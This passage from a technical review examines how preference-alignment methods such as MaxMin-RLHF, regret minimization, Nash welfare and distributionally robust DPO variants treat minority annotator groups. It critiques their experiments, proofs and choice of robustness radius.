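In the three-response example, a policy that mostly answers C gives the minority the lower reward, so the updates push towards B. When the majority's reward drops below the minority's, the updates push towards A. For these pushes to balance at the max-min mixture, about six updates in seven have to raise the minority's reward, although the minority is only a fifth of the population. If the two groups' rewards are weighted in that proportion, B and C are each worth 0.34 and A is worth 0.14.

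### Experiments with simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF with GPT-2 on film reviews. In their simulated data, 80% of annotators preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. A review can easily be both, so the experiment tests whether a method neglects the minority's preference more than how it handles conflicting preferences.

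The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 acting as the annotators. Each of three data sets has two groups with opposite instructions. In P1, one group favors answers a schoolchild could understand and the other favors answers only a PhD student could follow. The groups differ over concise versus thorough answers in P2, and over friendly, witty answers versus unfriendly ones in P3.

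On P1, the accuracy of a single reward model fell sharply for the smaller group as the annotator mix became more uneven.

| Annotator ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

The overall figure is the unweighted mean of the two groups' accuracies, which implies a test set split evenly between them. For a population with the same 10:1 mix as the annotators, overall accuracy would be 0.69, no worse than at 1:1. So pooling maintains average accuracy for such a population while the minority's accuracy falls below chance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that the harm to minorities arises in reward learning, again using controlled data.

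GPT-4 then judged the trained policies against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Each cell gives the two groups' win rates in per cent.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 57.78 / 55.56 |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 55.85 / 52.62 |
| One reward, 6:1 | 54.81 / 48.00 | 52.14 / 49.40 | 58.06 / 46.67 |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.11 / 45.08 | 53.96 / 45.98 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

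The 1:1 single-reward row is the fair baseline for MaxMin-RLHF, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe the method's training annotators as "evenly distributed in two clusters". Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF raised the worse-off group's win rate by 5.5 points on P1, 0.8 on P2 and 2.9 on P3. The gains over the 6:1 row are 9.5, 5.1 and 8.9 points, but they combine the effects of the method and of balanced data.

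With 50 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points if each prompt counts once. None of these differences from the 1:1 row is convincing alone, though all six are in the same direction. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the responses, so the results show how well the policy satisfied each group's preferences as GPT-4 represented them.

Both groups did better than under 1:1 training on every data set, which is odd because raising the minimum should usually make one group worse off when groups want opposite things. A plausible explanation is that two specialized reward models are more accurate than one blended model. Training a policy on the average of the two learned rewards would separate the effect of more accurate reward models from the effect of maximizing the minimum, but the experiment did not include this baseline.

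### When the minority is very small

A weakness of training a separate reward model for each group is that a small group supplies little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with different minority shares and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% to approach parity between the groups.

In their alternative, the reward models share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, and each group has a small separate output. This helps when the groups have something in common. In their film review task, the majority wanted short text, while the minority mainly wanted positive text but also preferred it short. In a second task, based on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority step-by-step ones. The scores below are the minority's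 average rewards.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true rewards gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so errors in the learned rewards lowered both methods' scores considerably. Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF overtook sharing when the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the common layer limits how well the reward model can fit a group with enough data. The mathematics results are also erratic, as MaxMin-RLHF scored higher for a 1% minority than for a 5% or 10% one.

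### Methods that minimize the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues combine their group policies into one by minimizing the largest regret. They express reward through DPO's formula, and the unknown term β log Z(x) cancels here too, so the calculation needs only the policies.

Optimizing this directly would take a lot of compute, because the current policy would have to keep generating text for all the group policies to score. The method instead uses an approximation that trains a shared policy with DPO for a few batches, weighting each annotator by the weights of the groups that person probably belongs to. It then estimates the regrets, updates the group weights much as group-robust DPO does but with regret in place of loss, and repeats.

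They tested this on simulated annotators based on survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The method's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for choosing among the group policies at random. On a second data set with artificial personalities, its largest regret was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for ordinary DPO.

In the survey experiment, the worst-off group was Mexico, which supplied 30% of the annotators, twice Britain's share, so the group with the most to gain need not be the smallest. The other three countries had no positive regret under the new method, so the shared policy served them at least as well as the policies trained for them. This suggests that the group policies were imperfect estimates of the best policy for each group.

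Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe their method, *MPO*, as a form of MaxMin-RLHF that needs less computation, but it also minimizes regret. It first normalizes each group's reward by subtracting β log E[exp(r/β)], where the expectation is over the reference policy. The subtracted term is the highest penalized reward that any policy could achieve for the group on that prompt, so maximizing the lowest normalized reward is the same as minimizing the largest penalized regret.

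That regret equals β times the KL divergence from the shared policy to the group's own best policy. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the group policies, which can be computed without further reinforcement learning. It favours responses that every group finds acceptable. If one group's policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 69%, 1% and 30%, and the other's gives 1%, 69% and 30%, their geometric mean gives C 64%, whereas an ordinary average would leave it at 30%.

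### The case for the minimum: comparable rewards

The argument for maximizing the lowest reward is that a shared policy should not serve one group badly so that another can do even better. This argument supports the rule only if the developer can compare rewards between groups, knows what the groups are, and accepts that a group's claim does not depend on its size.

Comparisons do not put different groups' rewards on a common scale. They depend only on reward differences, so adding 1 to all of a group's rewards does not change its choices. Doubling the rewards does change the choices under the Bradley-Terry model, but keeping the original rewards and halving the randomness in the group's choices would produce the same data. In the three-response example, these changes have large effects even though they cannot be identified from the comparisons.

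| Objective | Original rewards | Minority rewards plus 1 | Minority rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | A | A | A |
| Minimum reward | 3/7 B, 4/7 C | A | C |
| Maximum regret | 3/7 A, 4/7 C | 3/7 A, 4/7 C | 1/5 A, 4/5 C |

Adding 1 to the minority's rewards reverses the max-min result, which becomes the response the minority likes least. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that a group whose rewards are lower than the other groups' for every response will largely determine the policy, whatever the others want. Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that the lowest-reward group is the one whose own best policy spreads its probability most evenly. This cannot hold in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is lowest without changing any group's best policy.

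One reply is that any rule for trading one group's interests against another's needs some common measure. Average reward also depends on the scale, and the minority's rewards would have to be more than five times as large before C overtook A. But the choice of zero doesn't change how policies compare on average reward or regret, whereas comparing them on lowest reward requires both a common scale and a common zero. A developer could make the rule usable by setting each group's zero at the reward it gets from the reference policy, and setting the scale by assuming that all groups choose with equal randomness. The choice of zero would be a moral judgement that cannot be checked against the data.

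### The case for the minimum: settled groups

Suppose the minority in the example consists of two equal halves. One half assigns 0.8 to B and 0.6 to C, and the other assigns zero to everything. Averaging the two halves gives the minority's rewards in the original table, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. If the developer treats the halves as separate groups, the lowest reward is zero under every policy, so maximizing it doesn't favor any policy over another.

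Minimizing regret works better here, because indifferent people never have regret. But its answer also changes, from 4/7 C to 4/5 C, because the half that cares has more at stake than the minority's average.

Clustering derives the groups from the data, so the developer does not have to define them by hand. But the developer still chooses the number of groups, and Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum.

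Another response is to allow many overlapping groups instead of picking one division. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare the policy's performance for each group in a chosen collection with that of the best fixed mixture of responses for that group. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. However, their policy takes a user's group memberships as input, so it can give different people different answers. This removes much of the conflict that arises when a single policy receives indistinguishable prompts from different groups.

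### The case for the minimum: size does not matter

The max-min calculation does not use the shares of 80% and 20%. If the minority were one person in a thousand, the policy would still mix B and C, and 999 people would each lose 0.26 compared with C so that one could gain 0.04.

A defender of maximizing the lowest reward can answer that ignoring group size also protects small groups when they have more to lose. Maximizing the average can impose a severe loss on a few people for a slight gain to each member of a large majority. That is a good objection to pure averaging, but it does not justify ignoring the size of gains and losses, as maximizing the minimum does.

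Rewards are also harder to estimate accurately for small groups. Brodkey and colleagues' error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from a group. A developer would need about 100 times as many comparisons in total to reach the same accuracy for a group with 1% of the users as for the whole population. Max-min training is most sensitive to this error, because one underestimated reward can change the whole policy. A developer can reduce the risk by sharing data between groups or setting a minimum group size, but a minimum size gives up the principle that size should not matter.

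A less extreme rule is to maximize a power mean, which raises each group's reward to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p falls it gives more weight to low rewards. *Projection Optimization* (2025) connects MaxMin-RLHF to the limit as p approaches −∞.

### Average welfare, Nash welfare and regret

The best argument for the average is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to preference training. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. Someone who did not know which group they would belong to, and who wanted the highest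 expected reward, would choose A in the example.

Averaging the loss over comparisons does not maximize average welfare. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by a reward difference of 2 and 30% prefer B by 8. B's average reward is higher by 1, but pooled comparisons favour A by 62% to 38%. This happens because people with a difference of 2 already pick their preferred response 88% of the time, so those with a difference of 8 can pick theirs only a little more often. *The Sign Estimator* describes the general problem as weak preferences having too much influence and strong ones too little.

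*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that average reward cannot be recovered from anonymous comparisons, so collecting more of them would not help. A single reward model instead recovers a ranking by Borda count, the share of comparisons each response wins against a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda count tends to favour compromises over polarizing responses. So some of the harm to minorities that people attribute to utilitarian averaging comes from failing to measure how much people care.

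Nash welfare lies between the average and the minimum. It is the product of the rewards, so the same proportional gain counts equally for every group. If each group counts once, the best policy in the example always chooses C, giving rewards of 0.6 and 0.3. If each person counts once, the best policy chooses A half the time and C half the time, giving rewards of 0.8 and 0.15. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) summarizes work by Zhong and colleagues (2024), who trained single policies on learned group rewards under Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives.

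Doubling a group's rewards does not change the Nash solution, which removes one of the comparability problems. Adding a constant does change it, and adding 1 to the minority's rewards changes the answer to A. In bargaining theory, zero reward is the disagreement point, which *S2T-RLHF* (2026) defines as what each party receives if they reach no agreement. The reference policy is a natural candidate for this point. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that Nash welfare shares one weakness with the minimum, because a single person with zero welfare makes the whole objective zero.

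Minimizing regret does not lower the majority's reward for the sake of a group that no policy can please, but it favours groups with strong preferences. In the example, the majority has 1 at stake and the minority has 0.4. Equalizing their regrets gives the minority a reward of 0.17, little more than half of what it would get from C.

These rules all produce a compromise, but a policy could instead reproduce the range of opinion. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) train a model to pick an opinion as often as it occurs in a group and then write a response that expresses it. In the three-response example, this would mean giving A 80% of the time and B 20%, for a reward of 0.8 to the majority and 0.08 to the minority. The minority would regularly see its own view expressed but would be worse off than under any of the compromises.

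A policy can compromise less between groups if it has information about who is asking. Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group obtained about 93% of the welfare available from its best fixed mixture. The figure was 78% when everyone received the same mixture from Nash learning from human feedback, a method that optimizes directly for winning pairwise comparisons.

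## Robustness to reweighted data without group labels

Group-robust DPO and MaxMin-RLHF require a record of which group supplied each comparison, or at least which comparisons came from the same person. Many data sets include neither. A developer can still prepare for a different population of users by letting the adversary alter the data set as a whole. The developer's measure of distance between the observed data P and the adversary's distribution Q determines which changes this protects against.

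### What each distance allows the adversary to do

Total variation distance is the share of the total weight that has to move to turn P into Q. An adversary with radius ρ moves a share ρ of the weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. With ten equally weighted comparisons and a radius of 0.2, the two with the lowest loss drop from 0.1 to zero, the one with the highest loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the other seven stay at 0.1.

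KL divergence, the sum of Q log(Q/P), penalizes extreme changes more heavily than small ones. The adversary therefore spreads the extra weight over many hard comparisons instead of giving it all to one. But it can only reweight comparisons already in the data, so it can't make up for a missing topic, such as inheritance law, if no annotator ever saw a prompt about it.

Wasserstein distance removes this restriction. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand moves and how far. The sand represents probability, and the developer decides how far apart any two comparisons are. The adversary can then alter a prompt or response or swap a label, creating comparisons that nobody made. If all distinct comparisons are equally far apart, Wasserstein distance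 reduces to total variation, as Jian and Yang note for group weights.

A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the distance is specified. In the 80/20 example, a radius of 0.1 can raise the minority's share to 30% under total variation and to about 40% under KL divergence. Under Wasserstein distance, the share depends on the distance assigned to swapping a label.

### Where the exponential weights come from

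Suppose the data contain n comparisons with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, and each starts with weight 1/n. Under a KL limit, the adversary chooses weights q₁, …, qₙ to solve

maximize Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ, subject to Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ) ≤ ρ and Σ qᵢ = 1.

Give the first constraint a multiplier τ and the second a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero gives

ℓᵢ − τ (log(n qᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0,

and solving for qᵢ gives

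qᵢ = (1/n) exp((ℓᵢ − μ − τ) / τ).

The terms μ and τ in the numerator are the same for every comparison, so they only make the weights add up to one. Each weight is therefore proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ). The temperature τ sets how sharply the weights favour high losses, and it falls as the radius grows.

For two comparisons with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the table scales the weights so that ordinary training gives each a weight of 1.

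| Temperature | Weight at loss 0.1 | Weight at loss 1.0 | KL divergence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| τ = 1 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| τ = 0.1 | about 0 | about 2 | 0.69 |

These weights multiply the factor σ(−m) already in the DPO gradient. Ordinary DPO gives a comparison with a margin of −3 about 20 times the weight of one with a margin of 3. With τ = 1, the extra weights raise this ratio to about 400.

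### The 80/20 example without group labels

In the 80/20 example, B labels have the higher loss whenever the margin for A is positive, so the adversary raises their share as far as the radius allows. The policy then settles at the margin that is best for the new proportions.

| Share favouring B | KL radius needed | Total variation radius needed | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
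| 30% | 0.028 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.223 | 0.3 | 0 |

At any KL radius of 0.223 or more, the result is the same as for group-robust DPO with a shared prompt, even though the data has no group labels. A larger radius doesn't push the margin below zero, because the A labels would then have the higher loss and the adversary would upweight them instead.

Unlike group-robust DPO, the KL version accounts for the size of the minority. If only 1% of annotators preferred B, a radius of 0.223 would raise their share to about 13%, and equal shares would need a radius of 1.61. A developer can therefore protect a sizeable minority without giving a single dissenter control over the policy.

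With τ fixed instead of the radius, the margin is log 4 × τ/(1 + τ), which is 0.69 at τ = 1 and 0.13 at τ = 0.1. The robust objective therefore moves the policy partway back towards the reference policy. For this one pair, ordinary DPO would give exactly the same policy with β multiplied by (1 + τ)/τ, which is a factor of 2 at τ = 1.

### Hard comparisons are not a group of people

When a data set has only one prompt, all the high-loss comparisons come from the minority. Real data sets have many prompts, and the groups agree on most of them. Comparisons can also have high loss for other reasons, such as near-ties, unusual topics and mistakes.

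Suppose a data set has 800 comparisons from a majority group and 200 from a minority group. The policy has a loss of 0.1 on the easy comparisons and 1.6 on the hard ones. The minority's hard comparisons come from real disagreement with the majority, while the majority's come from difficult or badly labelled pairs.

| Group | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 720 | 80 | 0.25 |
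| Minority | 150 | 50 | 0.48 |

An adversary choosing between groups would shift weight to the minority, since its average loss is nearly twice as high.

An adversary with a KL limit treats all 130 hard comparisons alike. At τ = 0.5, they receive 75% of the weight, and the minority's total share rises from 20% to 33%. Lowering τ further can't raise the minority's share above 38%, because that is its share of the hard comparisons. If the majority's 80 hard comparisons had a loss of 3 instead of 1.6, perhaps because their labels were wrong, a low enough τ would move nearly all the weight to them and leave the minority with almost none.

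*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the adversary as concentrating on examples with high DPO loss, and lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations. Kim and colleagues avoid part of the problem with an uncertainty set that covers only the labels.

The worst-case loss still bounds the average loss of groups that nobody has identified, if the KL radius is large enough. Putting all the weight on a group that makes up a share η of the data requires a radius of log(1/η), or 1.61 for a fifth of the data. With that radius, reducing the worst-case loss to a given level guarantees that every group making up at least a fifth of the data has an average loss no higher than that level, however the groups are defined.

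But the guarantee is loose, because the same radius also covers the hardest fifth of the comparisons, whoever supplied them. In the example, those 200 comparisons have an average loss of 1.08, more than twice the minority's average. The objective therefore puts most of its weight on a set of comparisons that did not come from any single group.

### KLDPO and WDPO: the objectives and what was trained

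Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply two of these distances to the DPO loss ℓ. Both of their methods minimize the same kind of worst case:

- KLDPO: min over π, max over Q with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ, of E_Q[ℓ].
- WDPO: min over π, max over Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ, of E_Q[ℓ], where W is Wasserstein distance.

Both methods are presented as an alternative to group-robust DPO for a single data set that mixes many people's preferences, with no labels showing who gave which preference. In both cases, the algorithm used for training differs from the objective that is analysed.

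KLDPO computes the loss ℓᵢ on each comparison, weights it in proportion to exp((ℓᵢ − average loss)/τ), and takes a gradient step on the weighted sum. Subtracting the average has no effect when the weights are normalized to sum to one. Without that normalization, the mean weight exceeds one, which raises the effective learning rate.

The main departure is that the developer fixes τ and never sets a radius. In the exact problem, τ has to change whenever the losses do, so that the adversary always uses up the same radius. With τ fixed, the implied radius is zero at the start of training, when every loss is log 2, and changes as the losses spread out. Keeping the radius fixed would not be very hard, since Xu and colleagues' own proof reduces the worst case to a minimization over a single number:

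min over τ > 0 of τρ + τ log(average of exp(ℓ/τ)).

Training also computes the weights within a batch of 64 or 128 comparisons instead of over the whole data set. Xu and colleagues collect losses from all their processors because the few comparisons on each one gave very noisy weights. A comparison's weight still depends on which others are in its batch.

Their language model experiments set β to 0.01, which keeps the margins small and the losses close together, so the values of τ, from 0.005 to 0.1, are less extreme than they look next to the worked example. Two comparisons with margins of 0.05 and −0.05 differ in loss by 0.05. The harder one then gets 1.6 times the weight of the easier one at τ = 0.1, 148 times at τ = 0.01, and about 22,000 times at τ = 0.005. A value of τ chosen for one β may be far too high or too low for another.

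WDPO needs a larger approximation, because nobody can search over every possible rewording of a data set. Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem by Gao and colleagues, which shows that for small radii the worst case is close to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how quickly the loss changes with the input z:

average of ℓ + ρ₀ × √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ‖²).

The theorem assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That scale is right for random sampling error, which also shrinks as data accumulate. But if the annotators are in one country and the users in another, collecting more labels from the same annotators does not reduce the difference between the two groups.

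Two further changes make the method trainable. Discrete tokens have no gradient, so the penalty uses the gradient with respect to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. A small change to these embeddings may not correspond to any real sentence. Xu and colleagues also drop the square root so that they can compute the penalty one comparison at a time, on the grounds that √x is less than x. That inequality holds only when x exceeds 1, and a β of 0.01 makes these gradients smaller.

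The penalty also leaves out the label. The adversary in the exact objective can swap which response an annotator preferred, but the trained version omits such swaps because a label has no embedding. In practice, WDPO encourages a policy whose margins change little when the wording changes. It has no mechanism for raising the 20% in the 80/20 example to 30%, which is the kind of preference shift that Xu and colleagues set out to address.

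### How much data the robust policy needs

Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters of both methods approach the best robust parameters at a rate of n^(−1/4), whereas those of ordinary DPO approach their own optimum at n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and 4 times as much for ordinary DPO. The proofs assume a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from normalization.

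The slower rate comes from the method of proof. For ordinary DPO, the gradient of the loss is an average over n independent comparisons, so its random error shrinks like 1/√n, and the same rate for the parameter error follows directly. In the robust problem, the worst-case distribution changes with the policy, so this calculation fails. Xu and colleagues instead bound the error in the robust loss, which also shrinks like 1/√n, and convert it into a parameter error. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the parameter error, so the parameter error is only known to shrink like the square root of 1/√n, or n^(-1/4). They leave open whether a better proof could restore the faster rate.

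Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, find a gap in the argument. The argument shows that the observed and true robust losses are close for a policy fixed in advance, but then applies this result to the trained policy, which depends on the data. Repairing the proof requires a bound that holds for all policies at once, and that bound depends on the number of features.

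They also point out that the original bounds depend on the number of features, d, even though d does not appear in them. The bounds get worse as λ falls, where λ measures how well the comparisons cover the least-covered direction in feature space. With features scaled as in the proof, λ can't exceed 4/d, so the bound on the squared error grows at least in proportion to d.

Sahu and Wells obtain the faster rate for a different loss. Their method, DRO-REBEL, builds on REBEL, in which the policy writes two responses to a prompt and a reward model scores both. Training then uses squared error to fit the change in the policy's log-probabilities to the difference in scores. For the KL and Wasserstein versions of DRO-REBEL, they prove that the squared parameter error shrinks like d/n instead of √(d/n), so the error itself shrinks like n^(−1/2).

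They extend this result to KLDPO and WDPO in their introduction, but only conjecture it for DPO losses in their discussion and conclusion. The proof also assumes that the responses cover every feature direction at every stage of training, under every distribution the adversary might choose, which nobody can check for a large language model.

Jian and Yang's three-level method has a slower rate of n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group. All these results describe how quickly training finds the best robust policy for a given radius, but they do not show that this policy suits the people who will use it.

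### Emotion mixtures and ArmoRM objectives

Xu and colleagues' first experiment uses GPT-2, a small language model, and a classifier that scores text for anger, fear and three other emotions. They define a reward as α × anger + (1 − α) × fear, and also test a version that multiplies powers of the two scores. The training labels come from the reward with α = 0.1, so they mostly favour fearful text. They then measure the reward at values of α from 0 to 1.

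DPO did best near its training mixture and got worse as the test reward moved towards anger. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO under the shift, and their performance stayed roughly level. Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment with 64 test prompts and described the gains of KLDPO and WDPO over DPO as modest. Sahu and Wells's own methods did better, and a version based on chi-squared divergence was the most stable.

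The training data contain no annotators who prefer angry text. The labels mostly reflect fear, with some randomness from the Bradley-Terry model, so reweighting cannot recover an angry minority. A likelier explanation is that the robust methods specialize less and stay closer to the reference policy. A DPO run with a larger β might do the same, but Xu and colleagues used one β for every emotion run, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the robust methods from that of a larger β.

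The second experiment uses LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained on labels from an equal mixture of two objectives and tested on five individual objectives, at least three of which were not used in training. Across three training mixtures, KLDPO and WDPO scored higher than DPO on all five test objectives.

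One of those mixtures combined correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the five test objectives, so the robust methods beat DPO even on objectives it was trained on. Protection against a shift should usually reduce performance when no shift occurs, so this improvement looks more like reduced overfitting. The objectives are also a mild test of conflicting preferences, since a more correct response is often more helpful and coherent too.

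### The leaderboard results

For their largest experiment, Xu and colleagues had the model write ten responses to each prompt, then paired the best and worst according to ArmoRM's overall score. They tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with objectively correct answers. These cover instruction following (IFEval), multistep reasoning (MuSR), varied reasoning tasks (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

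| Model and training | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, KLDPO (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
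| LLaMA-3.1-8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's clearest gains are in instruction following and, for the two larger models, in mathematics. MuSR scores fell for all three models, most for the 8B model, from 0.44 to 0.36. Most of that drop comes from a task about tracking where people believe objects are, where the score fell from 0.40 to 0.26.

WDPO had a smaller effect. On the 3B model, it raised the IFEval score from 0.55 to 0.62 but lowered the MATH score from 0.08 to 0.06. There are no WDPO results for the 8B model because the penalty requires a second gradient computation at every step.

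The scores suggest that ordinary DPO damaged the 8B model, which scored 0.03 in mathematics, below the 0.08 of a model an eighth of its size. The table doesn't include scores from before preference training, so KLDPO's 0.22 could mean that it improved the model or only that it damaged it less than DPO did. Longer training does not explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues stopped DPO after two epochs, which they found to be its best point. They report no error bars.

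These benchmarks test whether models can follow instructions and solve equations, not what any group of people prefers. In all three experiments, reward models supplied the training labels, and Xu and colleagues simulated the shifts by changing how they scored the results. None of the experiments trained a model on one population's choices and tested it on another's.

### A test on human comparisons

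Sahu and Wells test a shift somewhat closer to one between real sources of preferences. They trained two LLaMA models on comparisons scored by ArmoRM and tested them on HH-RLHF, a data set of human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rate is the percentage of test comparisons on which the trained policy favours the human-preferred response more than the reference policy does.

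| Training | LLaMA 1B | LLaMA 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, not robust | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| KL version of DRO-REBEL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| Chi-squared version of DRO-REBEL | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

KLDPO improved on DPO by 2.0 and 2.5 points, not much more than the stated uncertainty of each figure. Switching from DPO to ordinary REBEL, which has no adversary, gained almost as much. Making REBEL robust added another 2.3 to 3.5 points for the versions in the table. The averages cover all the test comparisons, so they do not show whether any group of annotators gained or lost.

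Chi-squared divergence, which gave the best results, reweights the data more mildly than exponential weights do. Comparisons below a certain loss get no weight, and those above it get weight in proportion to the excess, so very hard comparisons dominate less. The formula Sahu and Wells print for this version mistakenly has a factor of √(2ρ) where the standard result has √(1 + 2ρ). For a radius ρ below 0.5, the printed expression has no minimum, so any working code must correct the formula or restrict the search.

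### Total variation and changes in the prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address a different concern, that users will send prompts unlike those in the training data. They optimize for the worst reweighting of the data within a set total variation distance, and apply this objective to reward models, DPO, and the reinforcement learning step. Each training step draws a batch, finds the worst weights within that distance, and takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss.

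The aim is to prepare for new prompts, but for reward models and DPO the adversary reweights whole comparisons. A comparison with a rare kind of prompt therefore gets the same weight as a mislabeled comparison with a common prompt if their losses are equal. The adversary also reweights within a batch, so a radius close to 1 puts all the weight on the batch's highest-loss comparison.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested it on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two other data sets, HHH Alignment and MT Bench. The last column gives the average score of their robust reward models on RewardBench, a separate test.

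| Radius | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT Bench | Reward model, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 61.0 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 56.2 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 54.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 46.4 |

Robust DPO gained up to 3.3 points on MT Bench and 1.4 on HHH Alignment. It gained even more on Unified-Feedback, where the data had not shifted, and that gain kept growing up to the largest radius. A method that sacrifices performance on unshifted data for robustness should not show this pattern. Perhaps ordinary DPO was undertrained, and concentrating on the hardest comparisons sped up learning.

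The average score for reward models rose by only 0.6 points (standard error 0.5) at a radius of 0.2 and fell by more than 11 points at 0.4. Even at 0.2, scores on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0 to 42.5, while reasoning scores rose from 66.8 to 71.4.

Mandal and colleagues also highlight a gain of 23.4 points on one reasoning subset, but it comes from a single, atypical run at a radius of 0.4. That run scored above 71 on every reasoning subset, while the average reasoning score over five runs at that radius was 52.1.

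In the reinforcement learning step, the differences were mostly around a point or less. The best result was on MT Bench at a radius of 0.1, where accuracy rose from 59.9 to 61.6 with a standard error of 1.0. Those runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of the natural policy gradient method that the convergence proof covers.

### Choosing the radius

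The radius should reflect how different the users will be from the annotators. If a developer expects users to split evenly between A and B when annotators split 80/20, the KL radius is 0.223. But a developer who knows the users' split can reweight the data to match it and doesn't need an adversary.

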